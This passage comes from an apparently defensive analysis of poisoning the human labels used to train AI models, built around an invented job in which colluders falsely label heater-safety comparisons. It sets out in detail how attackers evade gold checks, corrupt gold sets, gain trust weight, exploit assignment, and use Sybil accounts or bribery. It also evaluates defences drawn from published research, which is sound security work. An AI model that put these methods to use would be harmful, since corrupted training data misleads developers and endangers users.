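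In both simulations, average accuracy on gold stayed above the 70% pass mark. Once the plug-in had collected enough data, workers in the second job needed to answer only half the questions properly, and their gold accuracy fell by four percentage points. In versions of the first job with less gold or fewer judgments per question, workers could finish in a fifth of the original time, and a dataset made up largely of guesses would have passed the gold check.

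Those results assume that everyone colludes. Checco and colleagues estimate that if only 10% of the workers took part, they would save almost no time. That is reassuring about most crowds, but it depends on how the developer distributes the gold items. If she gave the same 25 to all 100 annotators in the invented job, five colluders would have all 25 in common, while only about six of the 10,000 ordinary comparisons would go to three or more of the colluders.

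Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones. In a separate experiment, 244 people from 46 countries sorted product reviews by whether they mentioned a problem with size or fit. Workers with a plug-in that correctly marked every gold item spent longer on those items without neglecting the others, and average accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.3%. Workers whose plug-in missed a third of the gold items did no better or worse than those without one. Checco and colleagues suspect that workers did better when they were less worried about hidden tests, but say the reasons are uncertain.

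The participants were ordinary workers who knew that the requester had supplied the plug-in, so the experiment is weak evidence of how saboteurs would behave. A targeted attacker with a list of gold items would use it to avoid detection rather than to save time. He would answer the heater gold items correctly and falsify the other heater labels, and the number of gold items in the slice would no longer matter.

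Checco and colleagues had limited success with countermeasures. Always giving workers the least-used gold item available made no statistically significant difference, and collecting more judgments per ordinary question helped only a little. Adding more gold made the attack harder, but they estimated that going from 4.4% to 12.4% gold would add 54% to the cost of the crowd's work. They considered it promising but expensive to generate gold questions that are always different or to disguise each page's underlying code, but tested neither. Their earlier paper, *Quality control attack schemes in crowdsourcing* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2019), concluded that the most common countermeasures are ineffective in practice, which seems right for the ones they simulated and less certain for the others.

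Hettiachchi and colleagues cite the problem of workers flagging repeated gold items, but their own method makes gold items less secret, because every message that tells a worker how she did on one also confirms that it was gold. A developer who wants the benefits of feedback should probably teach with one set of gold items and test with another that is kept secret.

For the invented job, a simpler remedy is for the developer to write 500 different gold items. Her annotators will give 2,500 gold answers between them, so each item will appear about five times, just like an ordinary comparison, and nobody will be able to pick out the gold items by counting repetitions. At an invented price of $5 to write and check each item, this would cost $2,500, a tenth of what she pays for ordinary labels. She can afford it because each annotator does so much work. Checco and colleagues likewise found that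 a job done by a few long-serving workers is harder to attack than one in which many people answer a page or two and leave.

Giving each annotator ten gold items in the heater slice would take 200 different heater questions, as many as the job originally contained. Giving each annotator three in each of the 50 slices would take 3,000 items and cost $15,000. Keeping the gold items secret and covering more slices both draw on the same budget.

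### False answers in the gold set

An attacker who can change the gold answers doesn't need to avoid the test. AATMF lists poisoning the gold set as a separate procedure and describes its logic as "corrupt the detector".

A few false answers in the gold set are enough to make the check fail more honest annotators than attackers. Suppose three of each annotator's 25 gold items are heater questions with the wrong answer on file. An honest annotator will usually miss all three, and her chance of failing rises from 3% to about 32%. An accomplice who always gives the false heater answer will match all three and fail less than 2% of the time. The developer would dismiss about a third of her honest staff and keep nearly all of the accomplices. If she also gave feedback on gold items, this would teach the remaining honest annotators to give the false answer.

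This version of the attack should be easy to notice, because 90% of honest annotators would miss the same three items. *SemStyle* (2018), a paper on writing image captions in different styles, reports this kind of check. The researchers revised or removed gold questions that workers kept missing. But a developer who looks only at each person's total score will blame the annotators for errors in the gold items.

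Gold can also be corrupted without an insider. *SemStyle* reports adding questions to its gold set when all three annotators had agreed on an answer, as CrowdFlower's documentation suggested. This saves expert time, but it lets annotators set some of the answers they are tested against. If honest annotators are right 90% of the time, only about 0.14% of unanimous answers will be wrong. If 20 of the 100 annotators are colluding on heater questions, about 5.6% of unanimous answers to those questions will be wrong, and each one added to the gold set will count against honest annotators who answer correctly. Google's *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units*, a patent filing, describes choosing gold from workers' responses while taking the workers' accuracy into account. That should filter out careless workers, but not attackers who have earned good records.

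Independent verification deals with most of this. The people who write the gold should not recruit or supervise the annotators it will test, or be among them. A second expert should then label each item without seeing the first expert's answer, because an expert who sees it may approve it without checking. If the second expert is right 95% of the time, she will expose 95% of planted answers, and two such experts working separately will expose 99.75%. Rotation, or replacing old gold items with new ones, limits how long a leaked list stays useful. Logs of who has opened or edited the gold set won't block a leak, but they give investigators a starting point, and a warning about them may deter an insider.

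None of this is very expensive for 500 items. The difficult part is probably organisational, because a vendor that writes, checks and administers its own gold has to let someone else see how its annotators perform.

### Questions that experts answer differently

Blind relabelling can show that two experts disagree, but not which of them is right, and sometimes neither is wrong. Keynote slides by Alonso report annotators' agreement on three questions about tweets, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two questions scored 0.888 and 0.708. The third and main question, which involved judgments such as whether a tweet was funny or aroused curiosity, scored 0.160, and more careful checking of the gold would not have produced a correct answer to it.

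The usual solution is to leave disputed items out of the gold set. Google's filing proposes removing gold that is too subjective, and Liu, Cai and colleagues want gold with highly certain answers. This protects honest annotators from unfair tests, but it also lets an adaptive attacker predict which items won't be tests. He can answer truthfully when one heater is obviously on fire and lie about whether a model with a tip-over switch is safe in a bedroom overnight. If experts would split two to one on the second question, his answer can't be confidently marked as a mistake.

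If the developer instead keeps disputed items and treats the experts' majority view as correct, careful annotators who agree with the minority lose marks, and she ends up selecting people who share her experts' opinions.

A third possibility is to accept either answer and look for annotators who always favour the same side. If honest annotators were equally likely to choose either answer each time, only about one in 500 would favour the same side on all ten disputed items. But people's opinions aren't random. Someone who is cautious about heaters will be cautious every time, so her record will look just like that of an attacker hired by a rival manufacturer.

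### Residual risks

The simplest attack, in which one person mislabels a subject that the developer didn't think to test, is also the most likely to succeed. With 25 gold items placed at random, that person passes 93% of the time. If 20 people did the same thing, without coordinating or knowing which items were gold, about 19 would pass and contribute roughly 190 of the 1,000 labels in the slice.

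Attackers can also exploit the timing of gold checks. Under Figure Eight's default settings, a worker who completed nine pages after the entry quiz would see 19 gold items, ten of them in the quiz, so anyone who behaved well at the start would already have passed more than half of the checks. Spreading gold evenly through the job reduces this risk, and long-run trust scores extend the same idea over many jobs.

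A leaked gold list is probably less likely than either of these, but it would do more damage. A whole group could falsify any slice of the data and still earn excellent gold scores, which may then win them more work or give their labels more weight. The developer can test for a leak by having an expert label a random sample of each annotator's ordinary items, then comparing the annotator's accuracy on that sample with their gold score. This would expose people who guessed most of their ordinary labels, but it would rarely expose the heater attacker, because a random sample of 25 of his 500 ordinary labels has about a 60% chance of containing no heater question.

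## The case for redundant labelling, and what gets past it

Redundant labelling protects the heater questions even if the developer never suspects an attack on them. Every comparison goes to five annotators, so the developer can check a false label on any subject against four others. The defence weakens when attackers hold a large share of the accounts, or when a few attackers can arrange to label the same comparisons.

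### Majority voting

A majority vote keeps the answer that more annotators chose. With five annotators and two options, the final label is wrong only if at least three of the five are wrong. If each one errs 10% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of that is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

The calculation holds only if the annotators' mistakes are independent, meaning that, for a given right answer, one annotator's mistake does not make another's more likely. If a badly worded comparison misled all five annotators, their five labels would be no better than one.

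The best argument for redundancy is that it needs no known answers. The developer doesn't have to write gold items, keep them secret or guess which subjects to test. Voting can also correct false labels, whereas a gold check can only identify people whose work the developer should discard. In the invented job, the lone attacker's false label wins the vote on a heater comparison only if at least two of the other four annotators make honest mistakes on it, which happens about 5% of the time. His ten false labels would spoil about half a comparison on average, even if the developer never identified him. Gold items placed at random would miss him 93% of the time, leaving all ten false labels in the data.

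A colluding group does better. If attackers hold a share s of the accounts and always give the wrong answer about heaters, each heater label is wrong with probability s + 0.1(1 − s). The table gives the percentage of heater comparisons that end up with the wrong label. The last column assumes a lower honest accuracy of 84%, the figure implied by the agreement rate among OpenAI's labellers.

| Attackers' share of accounts | One label | Majority of five | Majority of nine | Majority of five, honest accuracy 84% |
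|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 19% | 5% | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| 30% | 37% | 27% | 21% | 34% |

These figures assume each annotator on a comparison is drawn independently from the pool. Drawing five different people from 100, as happens in this job, would lower the 5% and the 27% by less than half a percentage point each.

If attackers hold 10% of the accounts, about ten of the 200 heater comparisons end up wrong with five labels each, and nine labels each would cut that to about three. If attackers hold 30%, about 53 end up wrong, and nine labels would still leave 41. The four extra labels per comparison would cost another $20,000 in either case. At 44%, each heater label is as likely to be wrong as right, and above that, extra labels make the result worse.

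When 10% of annotators are attackers, they rarely fill three of the five places on a comparison. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong labels come from comparisons where one or two attackers voted and honest annotators' mistakes completed the majority. Training honest annotators better therefore defends against poisoning as well as carelessness.

The damage is also hard to see from the overall error rate. If attackers controlled 30% of the accounts, about 1.4% of the 10,000 final labels would be wrong, compared with 0.9% if everyone were honest.

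### The Dawid-Skene method

A majority vote gives a careless annotator as much say as a careful one. The Dawid-Skene method, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1979, estimates each annotator's reliability from the labels alone:

1. Guess the right label for every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with those guesses to estimate her error rates.
3. Work out the labels again, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.
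4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop changing.

The simplest version gives each annotator a single accuracy, p. Ma and Olshevsky (2020) explain in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* that, for a choice between two options, the best weight for her vote is log(p / (1 − p)). An annotator who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.9, and one who is right 65% of the time gets 0.6, so one of the first kind can outvote two of the second. An annotator who answers at random gets zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so her vote counts as evidence for the other answer.

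The full version estimates separate error rates for each correct answer. This would help with the worker who put almost every website in category G, because her G labels would count for little while her rare other labels could still count for a lot.

Dawid-Skene handles crude attackers well. Suppose 30 of the 100 annotators flip half their answers. Majority voting would leave about 7.4% of the final labels wrong. If Dawid-Skene estimated everyone's accuracy correctly, it would ignore those 30 and leave about 3.7% wrong.

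Like the majority-vote calculation, the method assumes that annotators err independently. It also assumes that each annotator's error rates stay the same from item to item. A targeted attacker who lies only about heaters breaks the second assumption, and a colluding group breaks both.

Redundant labelling also needs most of the information in the labels to come from honest people. The possibility that most annotators are usually right fits the data no better than the possibility that most are usually wrong and every label should be reversed. Starting from the majority's answers assumes that most are usually right. Steinhardt and colleagues' method works without an honest majority only because a manager rates some items herself.

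### Why random assignment matters

The calculations so far assume that the platform decides who labels what. If annotators could browse the comparisons and choose which to label, three colluding accounts could each label all 200 heater comparisons, well within the usual workload of 500. They would outvote the two honest annotators on each comparison and control the whole slice with 3% of the accounts.

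Under random assignment, the chance that all three colluders are assigned the same comparison is about 1 in 16,000. About 1.7% of the heater labels, or three or four comparisons, would be wrong, and half of those would have been wrong anyway. Random assignment therefore provides much of the protection that a developer might credit to voting.

A skip button can undo this protection if it lets an attacker pass over other subjects until a heater question appears. Routing work by expertise can also undo it. If only ten annotators qualify to answer questions about electrical safety, three attackers among them hold 30% of the eligible accounts.

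Ma and Olshevsky raise a similar concern about review sites such as Yelp, where people choose what to rate. When few reviewers have rated the same businesses, even a few dishonest reviewers might skew the results. They suggest that sites could recommend some businesses at random, so that more reviewers rate the same ones.

### Tests with planted attackers

*Confident in the Crowd* (Burke and Klein, 2021) compared five ways of combining labels in a simulation. The pool contained 40 ordinary workers with an average accuracy of 60%, five known experts with an average of 85%, and up to 40 adversaries with an average of 15%. Each question had two possible answers, and the questions varied in difficulty.

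One of the five methods was a plain majority vote. Another weighted each worker by how often she had agreed with the earlier consensus. The other three were likelihood methods, which estimate the probability that each label is correct and add workers when it is too low.

In a separate test of how the methods improved with experience, majority voting averaged 71% accuracy and weighted voting 78%, and all three likelihood methods did better than both. But as the number of adversaries grew, weighted voting lost accuracy fastest, falling below majority voting when adversaries made up about 30% of the pool. Two of the likelihood methods stayed accurate up to about 35%, although their results varied more and more between runs.

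The collapse probably happened because the method weighted workers by their agreement with the crowd. With workers this weak, the average answer becomes no better than a coin toss once adversaries make up roughly a quarter of the pool. Beyond that point, workers who agree with the crowd are often agreeing with the adversaries, and the method gives them more influence.

The 35% figure slightly overstates the resilience of the likelihood methods, because they could use the known experts' labels when the answer remained uncertain. Some of that resilience may therefore come from trusted labels. The simulation also tested only crude attackers, and someone who is wrong 85% of the time on everything is far easier to identify than someone who lies about one subject.

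Ma and Olshevsky used real labels from 17 public datasets and replaced randomly chosen workers with simulated attackers. Their algorithm estimates workers' skills from how often pairs of workers agree, and discards the most extreme estimates in each round so that a few corrupt workers cannot distort the others. It had lower error than majority voting and a range of published methods on 16 of the 17 datasets, and on several large ones it was the only method that still worked when about half the workers were corrupt. It did not have the lowest error on the remaining dataset because the honest workers there were unreliable. Other methods sometimes did better when there were no attackers, so the protection can slightly reduce accuracy.

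The simulated attackers included some who always answered wrongly, some who answered at random and some who copied one another. The most damaging attackers coordinated closely, shared work with many other people and usually answered wrongly. This is a wider range than Burke and Klein tried, but Ma and Olshevsky's strategies still differ mainly in how often attackers are wrong overall, not in which subject they lie about.

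Comparing pairs of annotators would reveal little about the heater attack. In the invented job, any two annotators share about 20 comparisons, and on average 0.4 of those concern heaters. Two colluders would therefore agree about as often as two honest annotators do. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) groups annotators by their answering patterns to find adversaries. It reports tests on synthetic and real data but leaves "more advanced adversaries" to future research.

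### How attackers earn high weights

A method that learns weights from past agreement gives a high weight to anyone who usually agrees with the other annotators. The targeted attacker gives 59 wrong labels out of 500 on average, so he is 88% accurate. Dawid-Skene would give his vote a weight of about 2.0, compared with 2.2 for an honest annotator. On a heater comparison, three attackers would still outvote two honest annotators, by 6.0 to 4.4. In the invented job, Dawid-Skene would leave the 5% and 27% error rates almost unchanged.

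*Attack under Disguise* (2018) studies this weakness with an attack designed to do as much damage as possible while keeping the attackers' Dawid-Skene reliability estimates high. Tahmasebian et al., in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning*, warn that adversaries may answer some tasks reliably to get past the model of worker quality, then give wrong answers on the tasks they want to corrupt.

Numerical ratings give attackers more room, because they can shift a rating slightly instead of reversing it. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, tested two methods that weight workers by their closeness to the consensus. In one of them, a worker's weight is

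log(total squared distance of all workers from the consensus / this worker's squared distance).

The method alternates between updating the consensus and updating the weights. Attackers who pull the consensus towards their own ratings therefore look more accurate in the next round and gain more weight.

One dataset contained 700 short texts that 38 workers had rated for emotion from −100 to 100, with ten workers per text. Fang and colleagues targeted 60 texts and let the attackers see every honest rating. When attackers made up about 10% of the workers, there were four of them, with only one on each targeted text. The average squared change in the targeted ratings was 93.69, equivalent to about 9.7 points on the 200-point scale. In an ordinary average of eleven ratings, one rating would have to be about 107 points from the average of the others to have the same effect, so the weighting probably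 made the attack stronger.

The attackers did this partly by agreeing with honest workers on texts where they had little chance of changing the result, which raised their weight on the other texts. When they made up 20% of the workers, they ended up with higher weights than the honest workers. Attackers who rated at random did much less damage.

Fang and colleagues also tested two defences. The first sorts the ratings of each item, splits the workers into groups, takes a weighted average within each group and uses the median of those averages. The second removes the workers whose absence would change the results most. Both reduced the damage. The second reduced it more, but it requires the developer to know that an attack is under way and how many attackers there are, which a real developer would seldom know. With attackers making up 30% of the sources in a weather dataset, the first defence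 still left an average squared error of 14.57, equivalent to a typical error of roughly 3.8 degrees.

Knowing the targeted subject would help more than either defence. A lone attacker targeting heaters would disagree with the final label on about 9.5 of his ten heater comparisons, while an honest annotator would disagree on about one. But if attackers held 30% of the accounts, they would win many of the votes, so each attacker would disagree on only about 5.3 and each honest annotator on about 1.8.

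### What robust aggregation guarantees

Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, asked which rule for combining experts' answers to a yes-or-no question does best in the worst case when up to k experts may lie. The liars can collude and see everyone else's answer. For one common measure of error, the best rule is to discard the k lowest answers and the k highest, then average the rest. If five annotators answer 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, discarding one from each end leaves 1, 1 and 0, for an average of 0.67. Discarding two from each end leaves only the middle answer, which is the majority's choice.

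The rule stops being the best when attackers exceed a certain share of the panel. If honest experts are right 90% of the time and the two answers are equally likely beforehand, that limit is about 44% under the formula in Guo and Kong, which is also the share at which a majority vote does no better than chance. Above that limit, the best worst-case rule is to ignore the experts and always give the same answer.

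Even below the limit, the rule can make many errors. Its extra error, compared with an ideal judge who sees only the honest answers and knows how the experts' errors are related, could be as high as 11% when attackers make up 10% of the panel and 17.5% when they make up 30%. A larger panel does not lower these figures, because Guo and Kong allow honest experts' mistakes to be related in any way. Adding annotators helps only if their judgements are at least partly independent.

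This guarantee depends on who answers each question. Attackers with 30% of the accounts are well short of half the workforce, but random assignment would still give them at least three of the five places on about 16% of the heater comparisons. No way of counting votes can recover the right answer on those comparisons if the attackers' records look as good as everyone else's.

A majority vote may be robust enough in practice. Guo and Kong trained 100 classifiers on overlapping samples of images and had them decide whether an image belonged to a given class, such as cats. They then added adversaries that always opposed the majority of the honest models. Majority voting and a version of the trimmed rule both reached about 96% accuracy, while following a single randomly chosen model did much worse. Trimming probably matters more for numerical ratings.

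The guarantee in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) covers a whole crowd, even if almost half the workers make errors that vary by task and are related to one another in any way. But according to Ma and Olshevsky, it holds only if most workers label most items. Each annotator in the invented job sees only 5% of the comparisons.

Ma and Olshevsky drop that requirement, but their guarantee covers a smaller share of attackers. With randomly assigned work, that share falls slowly as the crowd grows, roughly as 1 / (2 log log n) for n workers, and is still about 16% for ten billion workers. Their experiments suggest that the method often works against a much larger share. However, the theorem guarantees correct estimates of honest workers' skills, not a correct label for every item. The developer could know exactly how good each honest annotator was and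 still get the wrong label for a heater comparison by three votes to two.

### Preference labels and honest disagreement

Many preference questions have no right answer, unlike the comparisons discussed so far. On these questions, majority voting makes minority opinions look rarer than they are. If 30% of annotators sincerely prefer shorter safety warnings, a majority vote of five will record their preference on only about 16% of comparisons. A view held by 10% of annotators would win less than 1% of the time.

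The developer could train on all five labels, so that a view held by 30% of labellers made up 30% of the data. But attackers' labels would also keep their full share. With attackers on 10% of the accounts, 19% of the heater labels she trained on would be false, compared with 5% after a vote. Voting reduces the influence of small groups whether or not they are honest, so she has to decide for each subject whether losing honest minority views is worse than training on more false labels. Voting seems clearly better for heater safety, but keeping the disagreement may be worth the risk for tone or humour.

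Attackers also have more influence where honest annotators disagree. If honest annotators are evenly split on a comparison, one attacker among the five raises the chance that his preferred answer wins from 50% to 69%, and two attackers raise it to 88%. On a question with a clear answer, one attacker succeeds about 5% of the time.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study labellers who have different preferences and may misreport them to shift the model in their favour. They prove that a single strategic labeller can make the result of one existing training method almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, the labeller exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody, including him, cares about, because this gives him more influence over the features he does care about.

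Removing labellers' incentive to lie can greatly reduce their satisfaction with the resulting model. A method is strategyproof if no labeller can do better by misreporting than by telling the truth. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k labellers delivers at most 1/k of the average satisfaction that the best model would provide, or a fifth with five labellers.

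Their compromise fits a separate reward model to each labeller's choices, takes the median of the results and then tunes the language model cautiously to allow for uncertainty. Under restrictive assumptions, labellers gain less from lying as each one supplies more comparisons, and the language model approaches the best possible one as the numbers of labellers and comparisons both grow. This would be hard to apply in the invented job, where each annotator sees only about ten heater comparisons, so a reward model fitted to one annotator's choices would capture little of her views on heaters.

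A perfectly strategyproof method would remove any reason to misreport preferences, but a saboteur who truly wants the model to approve of unsafe heaters could say so honestly and still have his preference counted.

### Residual risks

A coalition with about 10% of the accounts is probably the most realistic threat to a job that assigns work at random. Voting would leave about ten of the 200 heater comparisons wrong, and the whole job's error rate would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. How easily one person can obtain ten accounts depends on the platform's identity checks.

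Poor assignment is more dangerous because it can give three accounts the whole slice, but it takes little effort to prevent. The developer can ask the vendor for a log of who received, skipped and answered each comparison, then check whether any group of annotators labelled heater questions together more often than expected by chance. She should check the smallest specialist pools first.

Voting also can't correct errors that all the annotators share, such as those caused by altered guidelines or by using the same AI model to write their answers. The annotators can then all agree on a wrong label, which leaves the developer no disagreement to investigate.

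## The case for controlling who labels, and what gets past it

An attacker who relies on several accounts has to open them and keep them open. Sybil controls make it hard for one person to open several accounts, and trust gating shuts out accounts whose past work looks bad or gives their labels less weight. Each defence needs the other, because a trust score belongs to an account and not to the person using it. A dismissed annotator who can return the next day under a new name loses only her work history.

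### How trust scores work

A platform can score annotators on gold items, on how often they agree with one another, and on how earlier customers judged their work. Gold results are the most reliable of these, but there are few of them. Agreement can be measured on every item that several annotators label, but colluders also score well on it once there are enough of them. Customer approval can cover years of work, but Jin, Gong and colleagues (2024) report in *RCTD* that customers overrate workers because of pressure from the platform or fear of retaliation. They also report that new workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk start with an approval rate of 100%.

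Jin and colleagues correct for short histories by using the lower end of the Wilson interval, a range that probably contains the worker's true approval rate. If customers approved a share p of a worker's n tasks, the corrected score is

(p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for the usual 95% interval. A perfect record over five tasks then scores 0.57, and a perfect record over 1,000 tasks scores 0.996.

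Workers can also grade each other. *WorkerRep* (2020) describes a design for a crowdsourcing platform that picks evaluators partly at random from peers with suitable skills and reputations. Peer grading saves the customer some work, but colluders can use it to raise their own scores and lower other people's. *WorkerRep* lists this among the attacks on such systems.

The developer can use the score to decide whom to admit, how much weight to give each vote, and whom to dismiss. New accounts have no record, so she can put them on probation. She might give them low-stakes subjects first, hold back their labels until they have passed enough gold checks, or limit how many of the five labels on a comparison can come from new accounts.

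### What gating can prevent

Dismissing an annotator deals with all their labels at once, whereas a vote has to outweigh them one at a time. If 30 of the 100 annotators in the invented job flipped half their answers and the developer found out only at the end, she would have paid $7,500 for 15,000 useless labels. If she caught them after 50 labels each, she would have paid $750 and could keep all of those labels out of the training set.

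Limits on new accounts can also help against targeted attackers. Suppose 30 of the accounts are new and all of them lie about heaters. With random assignment and a majority vote, they would spoil about 53 of the 200 heater comparisons. If the developer allowed only one new account per comparison, an attacker would succeed only when at least two of the other four annotators made honest mistakes, and about ten comparisons would be wrong. She would not need to know which accounts were hostile or what they were targeting.

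The attacker can keep labelling until his accounts are no longer new. If probation lasted for 500 labels and each label took a minute, he would need about 83 hours to get ten accounts through it. He would also earn $2,500 at the job's usual rate, so probation may not cost him any money. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing*, a survey by Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), mentions delayed payment as a deterrent to fraud. Delayed payment should be less effective against people who want to change the model than against people who need the wages.

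A long record makes it easy to spot an annotator who attacks repeatedly. If every honest annotator is right 90% of the time, their accuracy over 5,000 labels will usually be within about 0.4 percentage points of 90%. An annotator who poisoned 2% of their labels in each of ten jobs would be 1.8 points below 90%, which would almost never happen by chance.

### An attacker with an 88.2% score

Over a single job, the same gap of 1.8 points means much less. The lone heater attacker makes 59 mistakes on average, for a score of 88.2%. An honest annotator averages 90%, with a standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation) of

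√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 1.34 percentage points.

The attacker therefore scores about 1.3 standard deviations below the average honest labeller. The table shows what would happen if the developer knew the right answer to every comparison and dismissed every labeller below a minimum score.

| Minimum accuracy | Chance of dismissing the attacker | Honest annotators dismissed, out of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 46 |
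| 88% | 42% | 6 |
| 87% | 18% | 1 |
| 85% | 1% | Almost none |

A minimum score might be worth having against a larger group of attackers. If ten of the 100 annotators were attackers, a minimum of 88% would remove about four of them and five or six honest people. After a majority vote, about six heater comparisons would be wrong instead of ten.

But developers use annotators because they don't already know every right answer. With only 25 gold items per person, each score has a standard deviation of about six points from chance alone, so the attacker's 1.8-point gap shrinks to 0.3 standard deviations.

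More gold checks would not solve the problem if honest annotators differ in ability. If their true accuracies averaged 90% with a standard deviation of three points, more than a quarter of them would be less accurate than the attacker.

The attacker may even score among the best annotators. If he is right 95% of the time on everything except heaters, his overall score is 93.1%, higher than the scores of about 99% of annotators whose true accuracy is 90%. A developer who gave her safety questions to the highest scorers would select him.

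Scoring him separately on each subject would expose him, but that requires trusted answers about heaters, so the developer again has to guess the target.

### Earned, borrowed and bought trust

An attacker can work honestly for nine jobs and poison the tenth. His lifetime accuracy would be 89.8%, less than half a standard deviation below the honest average. Tracking accuracy over many jobs helps expose an attacker who poisons repeatedly, but it would miss this one because his honest jobs keep his average up.

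Wang, Li and colleagues write that workers who care about their reputation produce good work until they stop caring. Someone who plans to leave after one more job has no reason to care. The developer could give recent work more weight, or track changes in each annotator's strictness, as AATMF recommends. Ten wrong labels among 500 would barely affect either measure, but both might expose an account that a less careful person has taken over.

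An account can change hands and keep its record. *AVeCQ* (2023), a crowdsourcing design that uses cryptography to prove workers' quality scores, acknowledges that a worker who falls below the minimum for a task can get a qualified worker to submit a duplicate answer and split the payment. Someone who rents a good account also gets its access and voting weight. Identity checks at sign-up don't prevent this. Repeated checks at unpredictable times would make renting riskier, though the owner could still pass them for the renter.

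Bribery is even simpler, because nobody has to borrow anything. AATMF lists money, ideology, coercion, grievance and ego as ways to recruit insiders, and describes the workforce as large, often outsourced and unevenly vetted, with high turnover. In the invented job, an annotator earns $250. An attacker could triple her earnings by paying her another $500 to give false answers about heaters, and ten such bribes would cost him $5,000.

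The annotators would do the rest of their work normally, on their own computers, and receive their wages in their own bank accounts, so no Sybil control would flag them.

Bribery carries a risk that fake accounts don't, because the people the attacker approaches may report him. If each has a 10% chance of reporting him, he has about a 35% chance of approaching ten people without being reported. If he needs ten to accept and half refuse, he has to approach 20, and his chance falls to 12%. A reward for reporting bribes might therefore do more against this attack than another round of identity checks.

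AATMF's suggested defences against insiders include decoy items with known answers and a second person's approval for important changes, both rated HIGH. Decoy items are the same as gold items, and redundant labelling already provides a form of second approval.

### Why fake identities are hard to exclude

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that a system can learn little about who is behind its accounts unless it relies on a trusted authority. The paper is about networks of computers that store data or do calculations for one another, but its reasoning also applies to people.

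Without an authority, a platform can test newcomers itself or accept the word of members it has already admitted. To show that two accounts belong to different people, a test must demand something one person couldn't do alone, such as labelling two long batches in the same hour. Douceur proved four limits on these methods:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as at least ρ participants. Someone who can label five times as fast as the slowest honest annotator can keep five accounts going.
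- The platform must test all the accounts at once. Otherwise the attacker can pass with one account, then use the same resources to pass with the next, and so on without limit.
- If q existing members can vouch for a newcomer, then q attackers who get in can vouch for as many fake accounts as they like.
- If members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with only the minimum resources can obtain C / q identities (rounded down), where C is the number of honest members. With 90 honest annotators and a rule that three must vouch for each newcomer, he could get 30.

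A labelling platform is unlikely to meet these conditions. It would have to bring every annotator online at once, and an annotator who secretly used an AI model to label could probably do the work of several.

Douceur's proof leaves room for a central authority to prevent fake identities. A vendor that checks passports can act as that authority, or rely on the government that issued them. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, an authority can eliminate fake identities only if it gives each person exactly one identity and revokes lost or stolen ones. In practice, someone has to check for duplicates by hand or in person, which is costly for a large workforce.

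Cryptography does not remove that job. *AVeCQ* uses elaborate proofs to protect scores and payments, but still relies on a trusted registration authority to keep out Sybils. A cryptographic credential can show that an account holds a valid certificate, but someone must first make sure that each person receives only one.

### Devices, payments and human reviewers

Many platforms will settle for evidence that is easier to collect, such as phone numbers, IP addresses, device settings and bank details. AATMF also recommends grouping feedback by account age and timing, since a burst of activity from new accounts may indicate coordination. These signals are useful against someone who runs 20 accounts from one laptop, but less so against someone who buys a few phones.

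Douceur warned that systems often rely on an outside authority without noticing. A limit based on internet addresses depends on whoever hands out the addresses, and can fail if they change how they do so. Phone checks likewise weaken if one person can easily get several numbers.

Payment details are probably the best cheap signal for detecting fraud, because a fraudster has to collect the money somewhere. A saboteur doesn't need to collect it, so he can let ten acquaintances keep the wages from ten accounts and treat the money as an expense of the attack.

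Attackers have also paid crowd workers to create fake social network accounts, which got them past automated checks such as CAPTCHAs. *Social Turing Tests* (Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues, 2012) describes the websites used for this and reports a test of whether people could spot fake profiles on Facebook and Renren, a Chinese network. Experts did very well and almost never accused a real user. Paid crowd workers missed more fakes but also made almost no false accusations.

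Those results are encouraging for human review, but they are old and come from social networks, where reviewers could look at photographs, posts and friends. An annotator's account may contain little more than a name, a bank account and a list of answers. The researchers also found many of the fake Facebook profiles because their pictures were copied from elsewhere on the web, and an attacker can now generate new ones.

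### Clustering similar answers

The answers themselves can give colluders away. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, combined clustering with hidden gold items. Their method, SADU, first gives every pair of workers a similarity score. If two workers have m questions in common, the score is

R × (agreements − disagreements) / m, where R = 2 / (1 + 1.3^(−m)) − 1.

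R discounts pairs with little in common. It is 0.13 for one shared question, 0.37 for three and 0.99 for 20.

The method then merges the most similar workers into groups and keeps merging until no two groups meet the similarity cut-off. This cut-off is the similarity expected between an honest worker and a Sybil account that copies random answers, plus a margin of 0.10. Finally, the method tests each group on gold items and rejects any group whose majority gets too many wrong. Ten gold items can be enough because the whole group takes the test together.

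Yuan and colleagues simulated 100 workers, with five answers per question. One attacker controlled 60 of the accounts, which all gave the same random answer 90% of the time. On questions with two options, SADU caught 83% of the Sybil accounts, and 84% of the accounts it rejected were Sybils. Final accuracy rose from 51% to 85%, even though honest workers were in the minority.

Those percentages imply that SADU wrongly rejected about nine or ten of the 40 honest accounts, or nearly a quarter. It also wrongly flagged honest accounts more often when Sybils were rare, because the Sybil accounts had few questions in common and were harder to group.

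The researchers also caught a real attack on ChinaCrowds, a crowdsourcing platform, where one person controlled seven of the 12 worker accounts on a job. After 300 answers from ten of the accounts, SADU put all six Sybils among them into one group, along with one of the four honest workers. The six Sybils shared a bank account. SADU correctly classified the other two workers, who arrived later, after six questions each.

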